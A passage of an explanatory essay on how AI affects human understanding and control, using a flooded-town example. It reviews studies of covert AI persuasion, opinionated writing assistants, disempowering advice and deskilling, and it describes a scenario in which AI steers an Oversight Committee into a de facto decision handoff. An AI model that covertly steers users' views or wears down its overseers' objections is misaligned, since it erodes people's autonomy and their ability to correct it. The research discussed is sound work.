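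Some mathematicians are trying to extract ideas from the release without reading every proof in full. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) collects "instruments", its term for new objects, inequalities or ways of structuring a proof that might be useful elsewhere. It records whether each instrument has a formal proof, which other OpenAI manuscripts the instrument depends on and which earlier human work it most resembles. This is a sensible way to save effort, because one reusable idea can make several proofs easier to follow. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a website where mathematicians can examine, correct and discuss AI-generated results together, which started shortly before the October release.

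Others want to change what the profession rewards. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later in October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also recommends that the profession move away from valuing the first proof of a result above everything else, especially when AI tools could produce the proof with little work. Departments might even let job applicants omit their future research plans for now. If more mathematicians did this explanatory work, the field could explain more AI proofs, but the number of mathematicians would still limit how many.

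Another group has tried to influence the pace. After the release, AI enthusiasts called for formalising all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed the aim but thought a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage, and asked for a coordinated one. They have some influence over the libraries they help maintain, but they can't decide when OpenAI publishes.

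Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who had small doubts about one of his own theorems, challenged others to check it in Lean. Lean's creator, de Moura, recounts that a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze described the software as an assistant for finding a way through a jungle. A simpler proof is presumably easier to understand, so a community can verify a proof first and understand it later, as long as someone returns to study it.

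### Twice the code and no more reverts

Software companies have had a steadier version of the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted) within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. In the strictest comparison, AI use accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase. It could account for up to the whole doubling if AI also caused the rise that all developers shared.

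Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Applying the study's review rates to that growth gives a rough estimate of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
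| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Commented reviews grew about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, and AI reviewers covered most of the difference. Human review grew but covered a shrinking share of the work, which is close to what the growth-rate model predicts.

Even so, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This decline is evidence about whether the code worked, not whether reviewers understood it, because a revert happens when someone notices a fault and decides to remove the change that caused it. If AI systems write code that works, the revert rate will stay low whether reviewers study every line or approve everything unread.

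The revert rate is also a weak measure of whether code works. If 2 out of 100 changes are reverts one month and 4 out of 200 the next, the rate is the same although the number of reverts has doubled. In this study, the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold. He and colleagues add that their measures cover a short period and miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

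Approving a change without comment doesn't prove that a reviewer failed to understand it either, since a good reviewer may understand a clear change and have nothing to add. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers were not simply approving AI code without scrutiny. To find out what reviewers understood, the company would have to ask some of them to predict how a change behaves in an unfamiliar case, or to repair it without AI.

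The company may be an extreme example, because it gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, but reviews have become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. It compared how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines in June 2026 with the rate for all pull requests in early 2024. The rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest, so reviewers were also looking less closely at code that showed no sign of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects close most pull requests that people write with AI help without any explicit review. Those from people with little previous stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

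### What to delegate and how to label the rest

Heidari and Mohseni propose that, given such a gap, scientists may delegate a task to AI only if the task passes a two-part test. They assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so their argument should still hold as models improve. The first part of the test, human understanding, requires that the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so in future. The second, human direction, requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

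The first part applies to the community as a whole, so no single member has to understand everything. The community must be able to explain a result, to challenge and reject it, and to carry on if a particular AI system becomes unavailable. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to erode the last two abilities first.

If the town's engineers adopted the test, they could let AI check whether a flood calculation gives the same answer twice, provided they already understood the calculation. They would still have to decide for themselves what the answer means for the old neighbourhood. A new engineer would do the skill-building parts of the job without AI until she was competent. Since nobody can see whether she formed her own view before consulting AI, Heidari and Mohseni would judge her by whether she can defend the work without it, as universities already do in oral examinations.

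The test limits what a community hands over, but it doesn't cover results that come from outside, such as OpenAI's. Heidari and Mohseni therefore sort findings into verified and understood. A finding is verified when the community has confirmed it by methods it accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is understood when members can also explain, defend and contest it. People can use verified findings before they are understood.

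Four rules manage the gap between what AI finds and what people understand. Under two of them, a paper that reports a result found by AI must state whether any human can explain why it holds, and anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands must disclose that. Findings can also depend on one another. OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for instance, uses two other results from the same release to show that no general method can tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. If people understood 44% of findings, as in the second year of the growth-rate model, and a new argument relied on three picked at random, the chance that people understood all three would be only about 9%.

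The third rule treats explaining a verified finding as research in its own right, which funders should pay for and institutions should credit. The fourth gives priority to findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect human direction of AI systems.

These rules seem useful mainly because they stop a field from overestimating what it knows. Only the third adds capacity, and only to the extent that funders pay for it. The fourth directs the available capacity to the 117 proposals that most need it. Heidari and Mohseni would let each field decide how large a gap to accept. If AI results kept doubling, a field that set a maximum gap would reach it within a few years and then have to use fewer AI results or raise the maximum.

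Sceptics might answer that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers can compute by hand what their statistical software computes. Heidari and Mohseni reply that someone else, such as the toolmaker, usually still understood the computation. They compare AI proofs with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in the 1970s using a computer to check more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program, whereas an AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

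### When waiting costs lives

If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, people would die while researchers insisted on understanding every step. Someone may value understanding enough to spend a career on it, but that doesn't justify funding slower science.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework doesn't stop anyone from using a treatment. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and still use lithium that way. A drug found by AI could likewise go to patients once trials had shown that it worked, labelled as not yet explained. They add that people who use something nobody understands give up some of their ability to foresee, contest and correct the consequences, and that humanity's survival could one day depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on.

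Finally, they concede that speed should sometimes take priority over understanding, even within the research. On what they call an urgent-need track, researchers could leave the investigation and its interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically to suspend the requirement of understanding, the researchers must disclose the suspension, and understanding the results later must be a priority. People would still decide which questions matter and what the results mean for them.

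The track opens such decisions to review, but it too is limited by how much people can understand. If they already understand only 7% of what they receive, a promise to understand something later competes for their attention with every earlier promise. A democratic decision also takes time that an emergency may not allow, so the town would do better to agree beforehand on what would count as exceptional.

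The reply about anaesthesia answers most of the objection, because patients would still get the cure. The remaining issue is the budget, since Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones. The reply about correcting mistakes is weaker on their own assumptions, since an AI that is better at science might also be better at correcting scientific mistakes. They accept that this reason for understanding would matter less if people could verify that the AI was pursuing human aims. People would still need to understand enough to decide together what to pursue.

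The anaesthesia precedent also works less well for the town than for a hospital. Doctors have given anaesthetics to many patients and find out within hours whether each one wakes up. The town has only one barrier and won't find out whether it works until a severe storm. Until then, engineers can check the calculations and the concrete, but not how people will live behind the barrier. Such a plan should be among the first that residents take the time to understand, even if they let the system fix the pumps in the meantime.

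## How assistance changes what people want and can do

Residents who take the time to understand a flood plan will probably spend much of that time with an assistant, and this can change what they want and what they can do. The assistant may steer them towards a plan they would otherwise have rejected, or do so much of their work that they lose the skills they would need to disagree with it. In both cases residents lose some control over the town's goals to the assistant, or to whoever runs it, even if every forecast is accurate.

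### An adviser who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an adviser can steer people without lying, even when they reason perfectly and know exactly what the adviser wants. In the paper's example a prosecutor persuades a judge, but the same numbers apply to the flooded town.

Suppose residents assign a probability of 0.3 to Plan B, moving inland, being the best plan, and will approve it if that probability reaches 0.5. Their adviser is a firm that wants Plan B approved whether or not it is best. Before studying the plans, the firm publicly commits to recommending Plan B whenever it is best, and with probability 3/7 when it is not.

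The firm then recommends Plan B with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. When residents hear the recommendation, the probability that Plan B is best rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for them to approve it. So they approve Plan B 60% of the time, although they know it is best only 30% of the time. They would never approve it with no advice, and would approve it 30% of the time with full information.

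This advice gives the residents real information, but the firm gets all the benefit. Without the advice, the residents reject Plan B and are right 70% of the time. With it, they are right in the 30% of cases where Plan B is best and the 40% where the firm doesn't recommend it, which is also 70%.

A firm can follow such a rule honestly by choosing which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report the full result of an investigation, but decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The flood adviser might compare the plans over thirty years instead of eighty, if the shorter comparison always favours Plan B when that plan is best and often favours it even when it isn't.

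The result depends on the firm keeping to its rule after seeing the answer. A human adviser would be tempted to recommend Plan B every time, and residents who expected that would ignore the advice. An AI system could probably commit more credibly, because its developers fix much of its behaviour in advance and outsiders can test it on thousands of cases. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI and expects that defining every possible state of the world would usually be impossible in practice. The firm therefore couldn't find the perfect rule, but if it advised many towns it could still learn which comparisons tend to win votes.

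Residents can limit the steering by demanding more certainty. If they approve Plan B only when the probability that it is best is at least t, the firm can win approval at most 0.3/t of the time.

| Probability residents require | Share of other cases in which the firm recommends Plan B | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/7 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 2/7 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1/7 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |

If the town routinely demanded near-certainty, it would reject many plans that are probably best. It would do better to choose the tests itself.

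In this model the residents' values stay fixed, and the firm changes only their beliefs about the plans. Experiments with writing tools suggest that an assistant can also change people's attitudes.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side.

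People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as people who wrote alone, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Opinions in a later survey also shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. In that survey, 45% of those who had worked with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

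Laziness explains only part of why people leaned towards the assistant's side. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5% whole from its suggestions. Those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned towards its side, though only about half as much as those who hurried. Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's suggestions called them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

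*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others on 2,582 people. In the first, autocomplete suggestions that favoured standardised tests in schools shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people given the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

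In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand so they could compare each person's views before and after the task. They also warned some people about the bias before the task and told others about it right afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

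These experiments were not designed to show why this happens. The suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind. People may also infer what they think from what they have just written. If so, a resident who lets an assistant help with her letter to the council could come to believe the letter. She might avoid some of this by writing a first draft alone, although neither study tested that. Both studies surveyed people soon after they had written, so they don't show whether the new opinions last.

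### Open argument and quiet argument

An assistant can also argue its case openly, and AI systems are now better at this than the best human persuaders tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either a human or an AI system. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

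AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from speed and volume. An AI system replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. People could barely tell whether their partner was making things up.

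A council could therefore weaken an AI advocate considerably by limiting how much it may write. Kenton and colleagues had to limit their AI critic in the same way because it won by writing at length. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a large number of claims might leave people better informed, but only if the claims are accurate and people can absorb them.

Many people worry more about an assistant that slips its opinions into ordinary conversations than about one that argues openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters. Participants used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks, for tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.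 Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the shifts were 0.034 standard deviations for the eight weeks and 0.36 for the conversation.

The quiet chatbot had few opportunities to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of participants, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people the chatbot did reach was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention presumably has much less effect than a conversation devoted to the subject.

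This is reassuring if the worry is that a company will secretly try to shift a whole country's opinions. Participants also found the quiet chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. It is less reassuring for the town, where residents would open the assistant to discuss the flood plans, so it would never have to wait for the subject to come up.

An earlier part of Velez and colleagues' experiment is closer to the town's situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented a favourable view or weighed both sides. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

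| What people did | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Used a chatbot that slipped in arguments for eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| Discussed social media with a favourable chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 |
| Wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant (Jakesch and colleagues) | 0.19–0.22 |
| Had one openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 |

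The studies measured opinion in different ways, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a slanted assistant has perhaps half the effect of an open advocate when people are already discussing the subject, and very little effect otherwise.

Most of the persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. This only partly helps a town. If its council votes for the barrier on the evening of the conversation, the town will still have the barrier after the members return to their old opinions. Waiting a month between the last session with the assistant and the vote would do little harm and would remove some of the effect.

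Outsiders can also look for a slant directly in an assistant's replies. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors can ask it the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes. The town could keep the replies its residents receive and check whether the assistant mentions Plan B's drawbacks as often as Plan C's. This check would miss an assistant that described those plans fairly but always left out Plan D.

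### Taking the answer without checking it

Some people adopt an AI assistant's answers with little scrutiny and let those answers override their own judgement, so the assistant doesn't have to persuade them. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their three experiments, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Good advice made people more accurate, but bad advice made them less accurate than people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant made them more confident even when it led them to the wrong answer.

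In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI system. When the system's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own only about 33% of the time, but working with the system still made their judgements more biased.

Accepting answers unchecked can be sensible when the machine is much better than the person, as the experiments on overruling AI showed. The extra confidence is harder to defend, because it discourages people from looking for what is missing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. It could do more harm if it also happens with questions about values. A resident who admits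 she doesn't know whether she would mind moving has a reason to visit the new site and talk to her neighbours, but she may never go if the assistant supplies an answer.

Studies of real conversations give some idea of how often this happens. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought advice on what to do next, such as whether to take a job, in about 6% of a sample of one million conversations. Most such requests are presumably harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks: that users might be left with false beliefs, have value judgements made for them, or be led to act against their own values.

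They illustrate these with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife without her noticing. Or it might leave her beliefs and values intact but draft a public comment that doesn't express them, which she submits to the council because she is short of time.

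Severe cases were rare, occurring in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations depending on the domain, according to Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*. Even at the lower rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe cases daily. Severe cases were most common in personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including when to send them, and came back for the next line. A few, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted what they had sent.

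Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. They found that this potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on. They don't know why, but the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues' most troubling finding is that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. A developer who trains an assistant on such ratings could therefore make it more disempowering. They also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. They acknowledge that the ratings might instead reflect a robust wish to defer.

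### Skills that fade

People who rely on an assistant may also lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

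A fall of about a fifth in three months is striking, especially among experienced doctors. But nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They may also have got used to waiting for the highlight, a habit that might disappear more quickly than a lost skill would return.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. A randomly assigned half had an AI assistant, which did not save them a statistically significant amount of time. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI system's code.

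Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who mainly had it write or repair their code tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more. These groups were tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the better ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar loss outside the laboratory, where generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned. According to the paper, calculators and search engines saved time without the same loss. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a student using a chatbot can hand over that reasoning too. The effect also depended on supervision. This is consistent with the tutoring trials, in which a tutor that gave hints did much less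 harm than one that gave answers.

People may not notice the loss as it happens. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that software teams can lose their shared understanding of a system without realising it, partly because using AI inflates their confidence. The town's engineers could also go years without realising they had lost their understanding if the pumps kept working.

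### Which losses matter, and who gains

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. For example, they don't count someone with satellite navigation as disempowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars. By this standard, residents can safely forget how to calculate the flow through a pump, but they still need to know how to ask who will have to move.

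*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) draws a related distinction between a task or skill becoming obsolete and the practice that taught the skill becoming obsolete. The practice can still be useful if it taught judgement as well as producing something. An assistant can write a resident's letter of objection in seconds, but she may have needed to write it herself to find out whether she objects.

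Yao makes a conceptual argument and deliberately assumes an AI system that carries out every task perfectly. Even then, someone has to set its goals, justify its results, and be able to contest, refuse or revise what it does. Yao calls the gradual loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution" and thinks it is easy to miss because the first signs look like improvement. Essays and reports get better while the people who submit them become less able to defend them. Each time people successfully delegate a task, they also lose a chance to practice, so the loss compounds.

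Yao observes that old skills can narrow or pass to specialists, which is often efficient. In the town, residents might stop reading proposals while the official who configures the assistant gets better at reading them every year. The town would then be about as capable as before, but the residents would depend on the official. Chin and colleagues note that control is relative, so one group can control a situation even when another group has lost control of it.

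Capacity can also shift from residents to companies outside the town. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive AI systems could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models argue for. Giving both sides of a dispute the same assistant would not prevent this. If the assistant made a strong case for the barrier and a weak one for the wetlands, it would favor the barrier even though every resident could use it.

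Keeping a few local experts is not enough either. Yao argues that affected people need usable ways to get reasons and to challenge a decision, and that these can be missing even when experts still understand everything. The experts also retire. Heidari and Mohseni call understanding durable only if a community reproduces it in each new generation, and say that an archive of results isn't enough. The town would need young engineers who have argued with the assistant and sometimes won, and residents who have practised questioning both the engineers and the assistant.

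### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can also help people work out what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model guided people through a dialogue in which they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and developed their preferences. A second model then used the dialogue to predict how each person would judge new examples. In studies with 30 participants, its predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar model that lacked the reflective dialogue.

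This suggests that the dialogue brought out something real and fairly stable about each person without applying a single standard to everyone. The evidence is modest because the studies were small and measured how well a model could predict people's judgements, not whether people would have reached the same preferences alone or would still endorse them a month later. If a dialogue had given someone a new preference and then elicited it, the second model could have predicted that preference just as well.

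The reflective approach still seems much safer than having an assistant supply answers, because it has people react to cases, which gives them practice in the judgement they might otherwise lose.

An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. One that asks "What would you miss most?" will probably find more opponents of moving than one that asks "What would make you feel safe?" The town could measure this by giving randomly chosen residents assistants from different developers, all instructed to ask questions but not give advice, and surveying everyone again after a month. If residents' views then differed depending on which assistant they had used, the questions would have partly shaped those views.

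## How to tell whose goals they are

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a March 2026 draft by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, describes a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to run his kingdom. The king's word is law, and he could prevent a war by forbidding it. But anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind, because the king does what the vizier advises. The draft also gives a modern version from the scenario *AI 2027*. By July 2028 in that story, an army of superintelligent AI systems has instructions to obey a human Oversight Committee. The AI negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart by itself, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they eventually agreed.

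The flooded town's council could end up like this committee, even if every objection received an honest answer. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) raises the problem of how people would notice that they were losing their agency to machines, and the dispute over who directs a cyborg workflow did not solve it. The town needs a way to tell whether its council agrees with the AI or only repeats what it says.

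### What people hand over

Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. In a trust handoff, people rely on AI systems not to seriously harm them, though the systems could if they chose to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase trusts it not to insert a security flaw that he would miss. If he also accepts every design it suggests unless it is obviously insane, he has handed over decisions too.

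A trustworthy adviser can still lead people to outcomes they don't want. Kokotajlo gives the example of a nonprofit whose board hires a chief executive who would never lie to it or defy it. If the executive has different values or is more willing to take risks, the organisation may still move in a direction the board never intended.

A reader of the draft suggested adding "epistemic handoff". The reader wrote that if a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI system's briefings, this starts to look like a decision handoff in disguise. Similarly, a resident who sees only the plans' net benefits chooses Plan B herself, but whoever wrote the summary could have predicted her choice without knowing anything about her.

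Another reader, Onni, found the terms unclear. Kokotajlo hopes that AI systems watching one another might let people avoid a trust handoff, but he also describes this as one extreme of trust handoff. Onni points out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed them trust. Two people who argue about whether a handoff is inevitable may only disagree about what counts as one. Onni would rather ask how much oversight people keep, how well they have designed the checks, and whether one AI system holds the power or many competing ones do. Someone replying for the project denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable but agreed that they should be easier to measure.

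The criticism seems right about trust handoff, since almost any widely used system could do great harm if all its copies cooperated. Decision handoff is easier to measure, because an observer can compare how well the king's mind and the vizier's mind each predict what the kingdom does. But the mind of a good vizier who knows the king's wishes would also predict this well, so the comparison must be combined with an account of what makes a goal someone's own.

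### Wanting to want it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself by desires and values that belong to one's authentic self, rather than ones that others have simply imposed. Many accounts of autonomy start from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will. A Pomona College course page defines the paper's main terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move you to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. A "wanton" addict has never considered which of his desires he should act on.

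One resident of the flooded town favours moving inland because she never wants to think about the sea again. If she wishes that fear didn't rule her, she is like the unwilling addict taking another dose when she votes for Plan B. If she has thought about her fear and believes that anyone in her position ought to be afraid, the goal is hers. A councillor who always approves the top-ranked plan, and has never asked himself whether he wants rankings to decide for him, is more like the wanton.

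Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them. He later weakened this condition, partly because a trait can be a person's own even if she doesn't approve of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his revised account requires only that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire. The revised account suits a busy town better because residents don't have to examine every wish.

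However, an assistant can also shape the endorsement. It might spend an hour helping the frightened resident reflect, show her a photograph of a flooded kitchen at every step, and leave her fully endorsing her fear. Asking whether she endorses her endorsement wouldn't help, since the assistant could have shaped that too. Dworkin therefore also required what he called procedural independence. Vice (1999) explains in *Personal Autonomy* that this means nothing may influence the reflection in a way that makes it alien to the person. It is hard to say which influences do this, and Vice argues that someone could meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly not be autonomous.

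A resident might also decide, after careful thought, that she wants to be a person who follows her assistant. On accounts like Dworkin's, she can still be autonomous. Some philosophers reply that people under another's command aren't autonomous, however freely they accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this view could limit autonomy to people whose way of life a particular theory approves of. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) describes a related approach on which a person whose values are morally flawed, or clearly bad for her, may lack autonomy. That rule would be dangerous for the town, because an AI system with a better grasp of ethics could then overrule residents in the name of their own autonomy. It seems enough to say that the resident's decision to follow the assistant is her own, though a figure the assistant then uses, such as a loss of $0.7 million for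 each household moved, is not.

### An acceptable history

John Christman tried to deal with manipulated reflection by looking at how a desire arose. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if she paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

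Suppose two residents both now count each household moved as a loss of $1.2 million. One changed her mind when she learned about the old neighbourhood, and looking back, she doesn't object to how that happened. The other wrote to the council using an assistant that kept finishing her sentences with lines about lost neighbours. Like most people in the experiments on opinionated writing tools, she didn't notice its influence. When a friend later showed her the log, she said she would have switched the suggestions off. By Christman's conditions, the first resident's goal is her own and the second's is not, even though their figures are identical and both would have endorsed them on the night.

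The weakness is that the second resident judges the log with values the assistant may already have changed. If it had influenced her more thoroughly, she might have read the log and approved. The town could reduce this problem by asking residents in advance which kinds of influence they would object to, and comparing the logs with their answers. Christman later developed the idea into a test of "non-alienation", which *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) examines. Roughly, the test requires that a person who learned how she came to have a desire would not feel that it belongs to someone else.

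Mele noticed that the rationality condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele that he wanted it to cover the person's present thinking as well. This matters for long-standing goals, because a resident may have had excellent reasons to stay on her street forty years ago and may never have asked whether those reasons still hold now that the sea is higher.

A doubtful history doesn't always make a goal someone else's, either. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) cites the philosopher Noggle, who identifies cases in which manipulation may improve autonomy. For example, a friend might trick a resident into visiting the inland site by promising her lunch, and the visit might finally let her work out what she wants.

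### Could the assistant be part of the chooser?

These accounts all treat the assistant as an outside influence. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking inside the head. Players of the computer game Tetris can turn a falling shape in about one second in their minds, or in about 0.3 seconds with a button, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. A resident who changes the cost of a move on a screen to see which plan comes first is doing something similar.

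Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They argue that he believed the museum was there before he looked, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it. They count the notebook's entries among his beliefs because he uses it constantly, can consult it easily, automatically accepts what he reads in it, and consciously endorsed each entry in the past. They are less sure that the past endorsement is necessary. They also allow that other people can play the notebook's role, and suggest that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold part of the customer's desires.

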